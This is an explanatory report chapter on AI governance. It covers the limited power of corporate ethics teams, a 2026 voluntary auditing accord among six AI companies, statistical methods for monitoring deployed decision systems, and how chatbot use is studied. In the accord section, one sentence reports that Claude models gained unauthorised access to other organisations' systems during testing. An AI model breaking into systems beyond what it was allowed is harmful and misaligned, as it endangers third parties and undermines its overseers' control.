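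### Who can stop a launch inside a company

Most companies that release AI products don't need government approval, so the decision to release depends on who has power inside the company. Interviews with ethics staff suggest that they often have little power.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners. Many said their organisation's work on fairness was reactive, often prompted by bad publicity. Staff also found that their organisations' measures of success did not fit the work.

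Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied the problem more closely through 25 interviews with technology workers and identified three obstacles. Teams organised their work around product launches, so ethical concerns competed with a deadline. Companies rewarded measurable results, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships and knowledge that ethics staff relied on. Ethics staff had no formal authority, so they had to persuade one team after another, and they took a personal risk each time they raised a problem. The risk was greater for people from marginalised groups.

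These obstacles reinforce each other. Suppose an ethics specialist learns two weeks before launch that a chatbot gives worse medical answers in Spanish than in English. The product manager has to meet a launch date and a target for new users, and the company has never agreed how large a gap between languages is acceptable. The specialist might still prevail by appealing to a director they know, but would lose that option if a reorganisation moved the director elsewhere. If the company had set a maximum gap six months earlier, the specialist could point to a failed requirement, and the manager would have to ask for an exception.

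Both studies rely on interviews with people who agreed to talk about their work, and frustrated staff may be more willing to do so. The interviews are better evidence of how ethics work fails than of how often it fails. They also predate the current generation of products.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out a method for outside evaluation and interviewed six experts with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. One practical lesson was that the timing of an evaluation matters, because problems are usually cheaper to fix early.

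### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using principles, boards or reviews to look responsible when they have little effect on what an organisation does. Critics say companies also use them to argue that they don't need regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the group's own guidelines ethics washing in 2019, after it dropped the "red lines" he had helped to draft.

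It is easy to claim that a company's ethics team has no power but hard to prove it, because a good team does much of its work before anything goes wrong. Suppose a company reports that its team reviewed 200 launches and blocked none. The team may have no power, or it may have persuaded developers to fix problems early. If the company also reported that 40 products changed and six launched late, and gave the reasons, outsiders could examine a few of those cases.

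The most important sign of a real check is the authority to block a release. That authority should belong to someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch. Canada's Level III rule only partly achieves this, since the deputy head who can refuse a system also runs the department that wants it. The Treasury Board is further removed from the department. In a company, the equivalent might be a board committee that receives the ethics team's reports directly, so that a product manager cannot soften them first.

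If a company publishes its reasons for a release decision, people with no stake in the decision can see if it was weak. The company will need to keep trade secrets and security flaws private, but it can usually say which requirement a product failed and why it released the product anyway.

Outsiders also need enough access to check what the organisation tells them. When a Canadian department buys proprietary software, the directive requires the government to keep the right to test it, and to authorise outside parties to test it, for a specific audit, investigation or court case. Without this right, the supplier could be the only one able to examine the system.

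An organisation can fall short on all of this without acting in bad faith. A small firm may have no board committee and only one person who reviews ethics part-time. The shortfall becomes ethics washing when the firm tells customers or legislators that they can rely on this person's review as a safeguard.

### Outside auditors for six AI companies

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the most advanced AI models. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess the monitoring, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

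The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committees is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

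The auditors' task is to assess whether the controls work against dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems without anyone intending it. Anthropic had already reported four cases of this last kind, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

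These are serious risks, but they are a small part of what ethics by design covers. An auditor could approve every safety control without checking whether a chatbot stereotypes disabled people, reveals private details or gives worse answers in Spanish. The audit also would not cover a decision system that a bank or welfare office builds on one of these models. A customer who reads that an outside auditor has approved a company's safety controls could easily assume that the audit covered all of this.

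Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns of this misunderstanding and notes that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. The firm that helped design a company's controls could therefore also audit them. Desai runs a business that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who can do them, but the criticism is still valid. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods, state what they left out and submit to independent quality review.

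Kim and colleagues would also widen what evaluators examine. They distinguish an audit, which usually checks a system's results after release, from assurance, which also covers how people built the system and continues throughout its life. Their evaluators interview everyone from the organisation's leaders to the communities affected, compare the work with a list of good practices and recommend improvements. They applied the method to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better results. Showing this would take long studies of many systems.

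An outside evaluator is less likely than an internal team to have a conflict of interest but may lack access to important data, so the accord's plan to use both is sensible. It is less clear whether the auditors can influence a release. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, release a new model in January and receive the auditor's first findings in the summer.

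## Measuring the effects of decision systems in use

Amsterdam's welfare model passed its bias test but wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people when it was used on real applications. The city learned this because it kept measuring after the model went live. Post-deployment monitoring means repeating such measurements for as long as a system is in use. It is harder than testing because testers can choose cases whose correct answers they know, while an organisation running a live system cannot choose the cases and may never learn whether a particular decision was right.

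Many organisations do little to measure the effects of decision systems in use. Among US hospitals that used machine learning in their record systems in 2024, 58.1% monitored it after introducing it and 56.9% checked all or most models for bias, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

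### From a requirement to an alarm

Nobody can monitor a requirement such as "the model must not single out any group unfairly" until someone has made five choices. For a welfare screening model, they might look like this:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The false positive rate: of the people who need no investigation, the share the model flags |
| Groups | Women and men; Dutch and other nationals; parents and everyone else |
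| Time window | The past three months, recalculated every month |
| Threshold | A warning at a gap of 3 percentage points, suspension at 6 |
| Recipient | The head of the benefits department, with a copy to the city's auditor |

The choice of what to measure can change the result greatly. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version at four health systems. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, 25% of the patients whose score crossed the threshold developed sepsis during their stay. But when the researchers counted every score above the threshold separately, sepsis followed within four hours in only 4% of cases. A hospital drawing up a watchlist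 of patients needs the 25% figure, while the 4% figure is closer to what nurses experience if they have to respond to every alert.

A short time window reveals a problem sooner but contains fewer cases, and comparing more groups leaves fewer cases in each. Leaving a group out is also risky, as Amsterdam found when its bias analysis overlooked parents. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting two thresholds, one for a warning and one for stopping, so that staff can investigate a small change without switching the system off.

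The Mayo Clinic's radiology department runs 17 algorithms of its own, more than 10,000 times a week in total. Technical staff get daily automatic emails about failures, while managers and the doctors who proposed each algorithm can follow weekly dashboards (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*). A committee also requires a yearly review of each algorithm. One week, the number of runs for an algorithm that traces nerve pathways in the brain fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the scans and the system no longer recognised them. A measure of accuracy would have missed this fault because there were no outputs to check.

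*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* advises teams to write the monitoring plan before release, including the baseline, the data required, the people responsible and the conditions for withdrawing the system. The baseline is the most urgent because once a model has replaced caseworkers' screening, an office can no longer measure how often the caseworkers were wrong.

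### What NIST found

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed the state of monitoring in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sort monitoring into six categories in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. The examples in the last column apply these categories to a welfare model.

| Category | NIST's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of flags that investigators confirm |
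| Operations | Does it maintain consistent service? | Applications that never receive a score |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | How often caseworkers overrule a flag |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to learn which answers avoid a flag |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether flagged applicants received the required notice |
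| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether eligible people stop applying |

Fairness has no category of its own. A workshop participant's question about whether some groups suffer more harm than others is listed under large-scale impacts, but a gap in error rates between groups is equally a failure of functionality. An organisation that assigns each category to a different team should decide which team compares groups.

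Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. They report over 250 attendees in total, although their figures for the separate workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted passages from the papers and participants' remarks by theme. The result is a good list of what practitioners find difficult, focused on generative AI, but the study did not measure how common each difficulty is or test any remedy.

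Workshop participants wanted trusted guidelines for monitoring and better ways of sharing information about incidents. They also lacked performance baselines, agreed thresholds for acting, and reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. One participant called the uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Cost and a shortage of qualified staff made these problems harder to solve. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which suggests that researchers have paid too little attention to how people use these systems.

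### A sepsis model that missed most cases

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model shows the risk of hospitals relying on a developer's figures. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A common measure of such models is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65.

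*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, in earlier research on admitted patients, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the usual alert thresholds, and 12% of its alerts were right. It therefore missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and gave staff about seven false alerts for every correct one. These studies measured accuracy, so they do not show how many patients died or were treated late because of the model's errors. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, though a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already.

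The second version, released in 2022, did better at all four health systems, but its performance varied a great deal:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

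If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. Each site had already tuned the model to its own past patients, so even a tuned model needs local measurement. Wong and colleagues also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that accuracy followed each group's underlying rate of sepsis, with no major departures.

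By Epic's own count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a welfare model wrongly flags 5% of one group and 8% of another. An office that looks at too few cases will often miss this difference or see one that does not exist. The usual calculation allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and asks for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

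n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 7.84 comes from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. With error rates of 5% and 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,055 cases per group. If the rates were 5% and 6.5%, the difference would be half as large, and the office would need about 3,770 cases per group, roughly 3.6 times as many.

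Differences in error rates are hardest to detect for small groups. For example, an office might receive 200 applications a week from people who need no investigation, 20 of them disabled. The larger number of other applicants slightly reduces the sample needed, but detecting an error rate of 8% among disabled applicants against 5% among the others would still take about 690 disabled applicants, or eight months of data. With only one month's 80 disabled applicants, the office could reliably detect a problem only once their error rate had reached roughly 17%. It should know this before it commits to monthly checks.

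### Checking every week without false alarms

Each repeated test in a monitoring program adds to the chance of a false alarm. If an office runs 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. The office should expect two or three false alarms a year, and staff who investigate them and find nothing may start to ignore real ones.

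If the office added each week's cases to the earlier ones, the tests would no longer be independent, but about a third of fair models would still trigger an alarm within a year. The office could instead run each weekly test at a stricter significance level, 0.05/52, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm below 5%. Each test would then need about 2.2 times as many cases.

Sequential tests avoid most of this waste. Their guarantee holds however often the auditor looks, so the auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build one from an imaginary gambler who bets that a system is unfair. To compare how often a model flags women and men, it works like this:

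1. The auditor sets the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, say 5%, and starts with imaginary wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next pair of decisions, one about a woman and one about a man, the auditor chooses a bet using only past results. A bet of 0.25 on women means expecting the model to flag women more often.
3. If the model flags only the woman, the auditor multiplies the wealth by 1.25. If it flags only the man, the multiplier is 0.75. If it treats both alike, the wealth stays the same.
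4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 with each new pair, changing the bet as evidence accumulates.
5. If the wealth ever reaches 1/0.05, or 20, the auditor concludes that the model treats the groups differently.

When the model flags women and men equally often, a gain is as likely as a loss of the same size, so the gambler cannot expect to make money. Ville's inequality then implies that the gambler's chance of ever turning 1 into 20 is at most one in twenty, even if the audit runs for years. If the model flags 30% of women and 20% of men, a gambler who makes a constant bet of 0.25 reaches 20 after roughly 230 pairs on average, though some runs take much longer. A test with a fixed sample size and 80% power would need 290 people in each group. Auditors do not know the best bet in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use a rule that starts the bet at zero and adjusts it as results come in.

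The same procedure can compare false positive rates if the auditor includes only people who turned out to need no investigation. It can also allow a tolerance, since few requirements demand exactly equal rates. The auditor then plays two games at once, one for each direction of unfairness, and subtracts the tolerance from the difference in every round. A tolerance makes the audit take longer, about four times as long if the true gap is 10 percentage points and the tolerance is 5.

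Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with repeated ordinary tests, both corrected and uncorrected, on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. The uncorrected tests were occasionally faster than betting, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. The corrected tests were usually slower. The betting method also works when a model becomes unfair partway through, although it may miss a gap that opens briefly and closes again.

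Outside auditors can save effort in a similar way. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor submits test cases to a deployed model one at a time until the results show whether the fairness gap is within a tolerance. Some auditors can see the model's scores as well as its yes-or-no decisions, but tests that use the scores are only a proxy, because the legal or ethical question is usually about the decisions.

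### Detecting drift

Drift can mean that different people start to apply, or that the same answers on a form come to mean something else. An office can detect a change in applicants without knowing which decisions were correct. For a number such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of old and new applicants below each possible value and takes the largest difference. With 1,000 applicants in each period, a difference of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. A chi-squared test can detect changes in categories such as type of housing. Mayo uses both tests, and its system also raises an alert when a new scanner model appears.

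These tests become too sensitive when there is a lot of data. With 100,000 applicants in each period, a difference of 0.6 points is statistically significant, though it may have no practical effect. The office should therefore set both a significance level and the smallest difference that matters.

Drift often has ordinary causes, such as the new treatment guidelines and replacement laboratory equipment discussed in the interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger shock early in the coronavirus pandemic, when changes in patients and their symptoms raised the number of alerts from one sepsis model by 43% and the hospital temporarily disabled it.

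A slow change can stay below the alarm threshold every week. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitor can detect it by adding up how far each week's value exceeds a tolerated level. Suppose the office tolerates a weekly gap of 3 points between two groups and raises an alarm when the running total reaches 10. A steady gap of 5 points adds 2 each week, so the alarm comes in week five. The same gap would never trigger an alarm under a rule that reacts only to a single week above 8 points. Weeks below 3 points reduce the total, which cannot fall below zero.

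Research on monitoring fairness in this way is recent. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that two widely used open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, assess a model at a single moment. Amazon's commercial tool recalculates bias for each window of live data but judges every window separately, and the paper offers a CUSUM monitor as an open alternative. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to error gaps between groups of patients. It reports the average time before a false alarm and the delay before a true one, the two figures a hospital needs to set the alarm level, but describes the work as an initial probe. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built *FairMon*, a tool that lets analysts write a fairness measure as a short formal rule and checks it while decisions are being made. None of this work yet shows that monitoring has made a deployed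 system fairer.

The best evidence that fairness itself drifts comes from Davis and colleagues. They trained models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then measured the models' accuracy every quarter until 2023. The study used 1.74 million operations in all. These were research models that doctors did not use to treat anyone.

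The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients, so the gap widened. In a parallel version, the researchers decided when to update each model for the whole population using a detector called ADWIN, which compares recent errors with older ones and discards data that no longer fits. The pneumonia model needed four updates, which improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. In the readmission model, the updates reduced the gap between men and women almost to its starting size. A team that monitored only overall accuracy would have considered the updates to both models successful.

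Although this dataset was large, the researchers could compare only Black and white patients by race after dividing the cases into quarters, because the other racial groups had too few patients.

### Decisions that nobody checks

A welfare office investigates the people its model flags and usually pays the rest, so it learns how many flags were wrong but not how many problems the model missed. Without the number of missed problems, it cannot properly calculate the false positive rate either.

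A random audit sample solves this. Suppose the model flags 500 of 10,000 applications, and investigators find a problem in 200. The office then picks 500 of the 9,500 unflagged applications at random, checks them just as carefully, and finds problems in 10. Each audited application stands for 19, so the office can estimate the rest:

| | Problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 300 |
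| Not flagged (estimated) | 190 | 9,310 |

The false positive rate is 300/9,610, or 3.1%, and the model finds about half of all problems. That share may be as low as 37% or as high as 66%, because 10 problems in 500 cases are consistent with about 100 to 350 missed problems overall. For a small group, the office would need to draw extra cases and give each one less weight in the total. Chugg and colleagues' test can use such weighted samples.

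I did not find a published example from a welfare or tax office, but there are close parallels in medicine. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays an AI has called normal. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends re-reading some cases at fixed intervals without the tool's help, so that its answer cannot influence the reader.

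The audit burdens the people selected, since an investigation can be intrusive and delay a payment. The office can reduce this burden by paying applicants first and checking existing records before asking for anything more, or by rechecking old applications, as Amsterdam did. If an office considers even this too intrusive, it should ask whether it can justify investigating the people its model flags.

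### When group data is missing

To compare ethnic groups or disabled and non-disabled people, an organisation needs to know who belongs to each group, and often it does not. In Wong and colleagues' study, race was unknown for at most 8% of hospital visits, but many organisations never ask for this information. Data protection law may also restrict what they can collect.

Some analysts infer ethnicity from names and addresses. Random mistakes in the inference make real differences between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size, the model's true error rates for them are 8% and 5%, and the inference assigns 20% of each group to the other. The measured error rates become 7.4% and 5.6%, so the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.8. Detecting it would take about 2,940 cases per group instead of 1,055.

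The result is far worse when the group is a minority. If the group with the 8% error rate makes up only 10% of applicants, the same 20% mistake rate puts so many other people into it that only 31% of the people inferred to belong to it are real members. The measured gap then falls below 1 point, and an office could conclude that its model was fair when the inference was too inaccurate to reveal the difference.

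Errors in inferring ethnicity from names may also be systematic. People who took a spouse's surname may be missing from the inferred group, and if they have higher incomes than those who remain in it, the analysis confuses the effects of ethnicity and income. The measured gap can then be too large as well as too small. Disability is even harder to identify, because it can't be inferred from a name, and records of disability payments omit everyone who never claimed them.

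It is usually better to ask a random sample of applicants which group they belong to, with the same safeguards as for the recruitment software discussed earlier, and to report how many declined to answer. An office that must infer group membership can first check its method against people who have stated their group, and publish the error rate beside the result.

### When a system shapes its own data

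A deployed system influences the records that people later use to judge it. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 applicants, and 5% of applications in each contain an error. An office investigates 200 people in the north and 100 in the south, and finds 10 errors in the north and 5 in the south. If it then divides next year's investigations according to the number of errors found, it will again investigate twice as many people in the north. The imbalance can continue indefinitely even though both districts have the same error rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that such cycles can perpetuate unfairness even when developers have used methods meant to make the model fair.

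Comparing the share of investigations that find an error, which is 5% in both districts, would expose this mistake. The mistake would be harder to notice if investigators also searched more thoroughly where they expected fraud. A random audit by people who do not know a case's score or why it was selected protects against both problems.

The sepsis study had a subtler version of the problem, because its definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a doctor to order them, and the patient would then count as a sepsis case that the model had predicted correctly. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would not count as a case. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. But the hospitals had already been using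 alerts from the old model, so the comparison could not show what the records would have looked like without alerts.

### Outcomes that arrive years later

Sometimes the correct answer is known only long after the decision. If applicants eventually overturn 4% of a welfare office's decisions on appeal, but only a quarter of those appeals finish within two months of the decision, decisions made two months ago will appear to have an error rate of 1%. The office should compare error rates between decisions of the same age and, in the meantime, track earlier signs of problems, such as the number of new appeals.

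Since March 2018, the UK has used an algorithm to allocate donated livers. According to AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the algorithm predicts how long each patient would live with the available liver and how long without a transplant, then offers the liver to the patient with the largest difference. The scheme aims to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

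NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring of its liver offering scheme is unusually long and detailed. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025, could report two-year outcomes only for patients who had joined the list by September 2023. The full effect of a change made in 2025 on two-year outcomes will not be known until 2027 at the earliest. Faults in the process were found much sooner. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change that affected which patients appeared as candidates for a liver. Staff removed it after eight days. In 2023, after a discussion in the monitoring committee, staff set the score's weight for being in hospital to zero.

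The overall results give little cause for alarm. After the scheme began, 6% to 12% of patients, depending on the period, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

The ages of people who received livers changed (p = 0.00066), while the median age of people joining the list stayed between 54 and 56. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the change, but the p-value does not show who lost out or whether the change was justified. The algorithm does not allocate livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, yet the ages of people who received those livers also changed, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.039). Something other than the algorithm may therefore account for part of the shift.

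The score used to offer deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom gives younger patients reason for concern, because a patient predicted to survive longer without a transplant gets a lower score, even if already seriously ill. Total deaths on the waiting list could fall while younger patients waited longer, so a monitoring plan that tracked only the scheme's official aims could miss the harm. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), who include members of the scheme's monitoring group, say in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that they investigate signs of possible disadvantage.

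In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for the monitoring committee to continue with patients and members of the public involved. They also asked for independent experts to review the score and for a clear explanation of it, because they could not tell how much each factor counted towards it.

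## Tracking the effects of chatbots in use

The UK's liver score is used for one task, and doctors eventually learn how long each patient lived. A chatbot is much harder to monitor. People use it for tasks as different as fixing a spreadsheet and deciding whether to leave a marriage, so no single error rate covers them all. The marriage question also has no agreed right answer to compare the reply with. The conversations are private, and some possible harms, such as growing dependence, build up over months, so each conversation can look harmless on its own.

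Companies and researchers mainly use four methods, and each misses something important:

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated analysis of conversations | Common patterns, including unexpected ones | What users do afterwards | The company |
| Classifiers for particular harms | Signs of rare, serious problems | Harm that leaves no trace in the text | The company |
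| Trials and repeated surveys | Changes in people; trials can also show the cause | Rare harms | Whoever runs the study, sometimes the company |
| Tests by outsiders | Wrong answers and broken rules | How often real users meet them | The testers |

### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without staff having to read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

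1. **Extract.** An AI model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
2. **Cluster.** Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
3. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
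4. **Check.** Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information. This includes anything that could identify a small organisation or a village of 100 people.
5. **Arrange.** Clio sorts the groups, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

If several hundred people asked Claude for help with a letter from a benefits office, an analyst might see a group titled "Help with benefit appeals" and its share of all conversations, but none of the letters.

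Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to do it often.

Clio's main advantage is that analysts do not need to know in advance what they are looking for. Anthropic used it to check its own safety filters and found that they wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

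Clio cannot show what people do after a conversation. Because it discards small groups, it can also miss a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic looks for people who break its rules, it therefore turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check (steps 2 and 4), which still apply to research. A small number of authorised staff can then trace results to individual accounts.

### Studying values and loss of autonomy

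Researchers can also study which values a model expresses in real conversations. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) organised such values into a hierarchy in *Values in the Wild*. A developer could compare such a hierarchy with its document on how the model should behave. If the document lists honesty as a value but the model's relationship advice mostly expresses reassurance, the developer could investigate why. The comparison would not show whether the advice was good, since a model can stress honesty in an answer that is false.

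Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for conversations that could reduce people's control over their own lives. They rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks:

- **Distorted beliefs.** In a severe case, the chatbot confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- **Distorted value judgements.** In a severe case, the user relies on the chatbot to decide what is right and wrong.
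- **Distorted actions.** In a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

The sample was 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations would therefore hide the much higher rate in some topics.

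These figures measure risk, because a transcript rarely shows whether someone acted against their own values. A few transcripts do, such as those in which users sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and actions in 0.018%. They think both percentages are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

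The model's rating errors could make the figures too high or too low. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement, so it is weak support for an exact count of severe cases.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. A company that monitored only user satisfaction could therefore count these conversations as successes.

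For privacy reasons, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so someone who asked Claude about every small decision for six months might never have a conversation rated as severe. The researchers also chose the definitions themselves, and users might have chosen differently. For example, a person whose disability makes writing difficult could see having a chatbot draft every message as a gain in independence.

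### Letting outside researchers ask the questions

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The groups were a team at Stanford, a team at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only descriptions and totals. The Stanford team found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted.

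The research groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. But Anthropic chose the groups, paid for the analysis and made the final decision on which data to share. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic edited or withheld between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended groups in each study's data because they described ways around its safeguards. This arrangement gives researchers much more independence than a company report does, but less than a legal right of access would.

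The researchers also could not read the conversations behind a description, so they had trouble spotting badly worded questions. If a question asks what Claude did wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", the model will report a fault in every conversation. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. However, WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that worked on WildChat failed on the Claude data.

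### Counting rare harms

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or dependence:

| Sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
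| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the October rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

More than 170 clinicians helped with the October work. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions, including that of emotional reliance, which separates ordinary use from attachment that harms someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. Clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated ChatGPT's replies. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so expert ratings are not a firm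 ground truth.

Clinicians know a great deal about distress, but someone who has recovered from a psychotic episode may remember early signs that a psychiatrist rarely sees. OpenAI's account mentions no role for people with this experience.

Small classifier errors matter a great deal when the true rate is a fraction of one percent. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users, or 0.15%, are planning suicide. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

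| | Planning suicide | Not planning suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |

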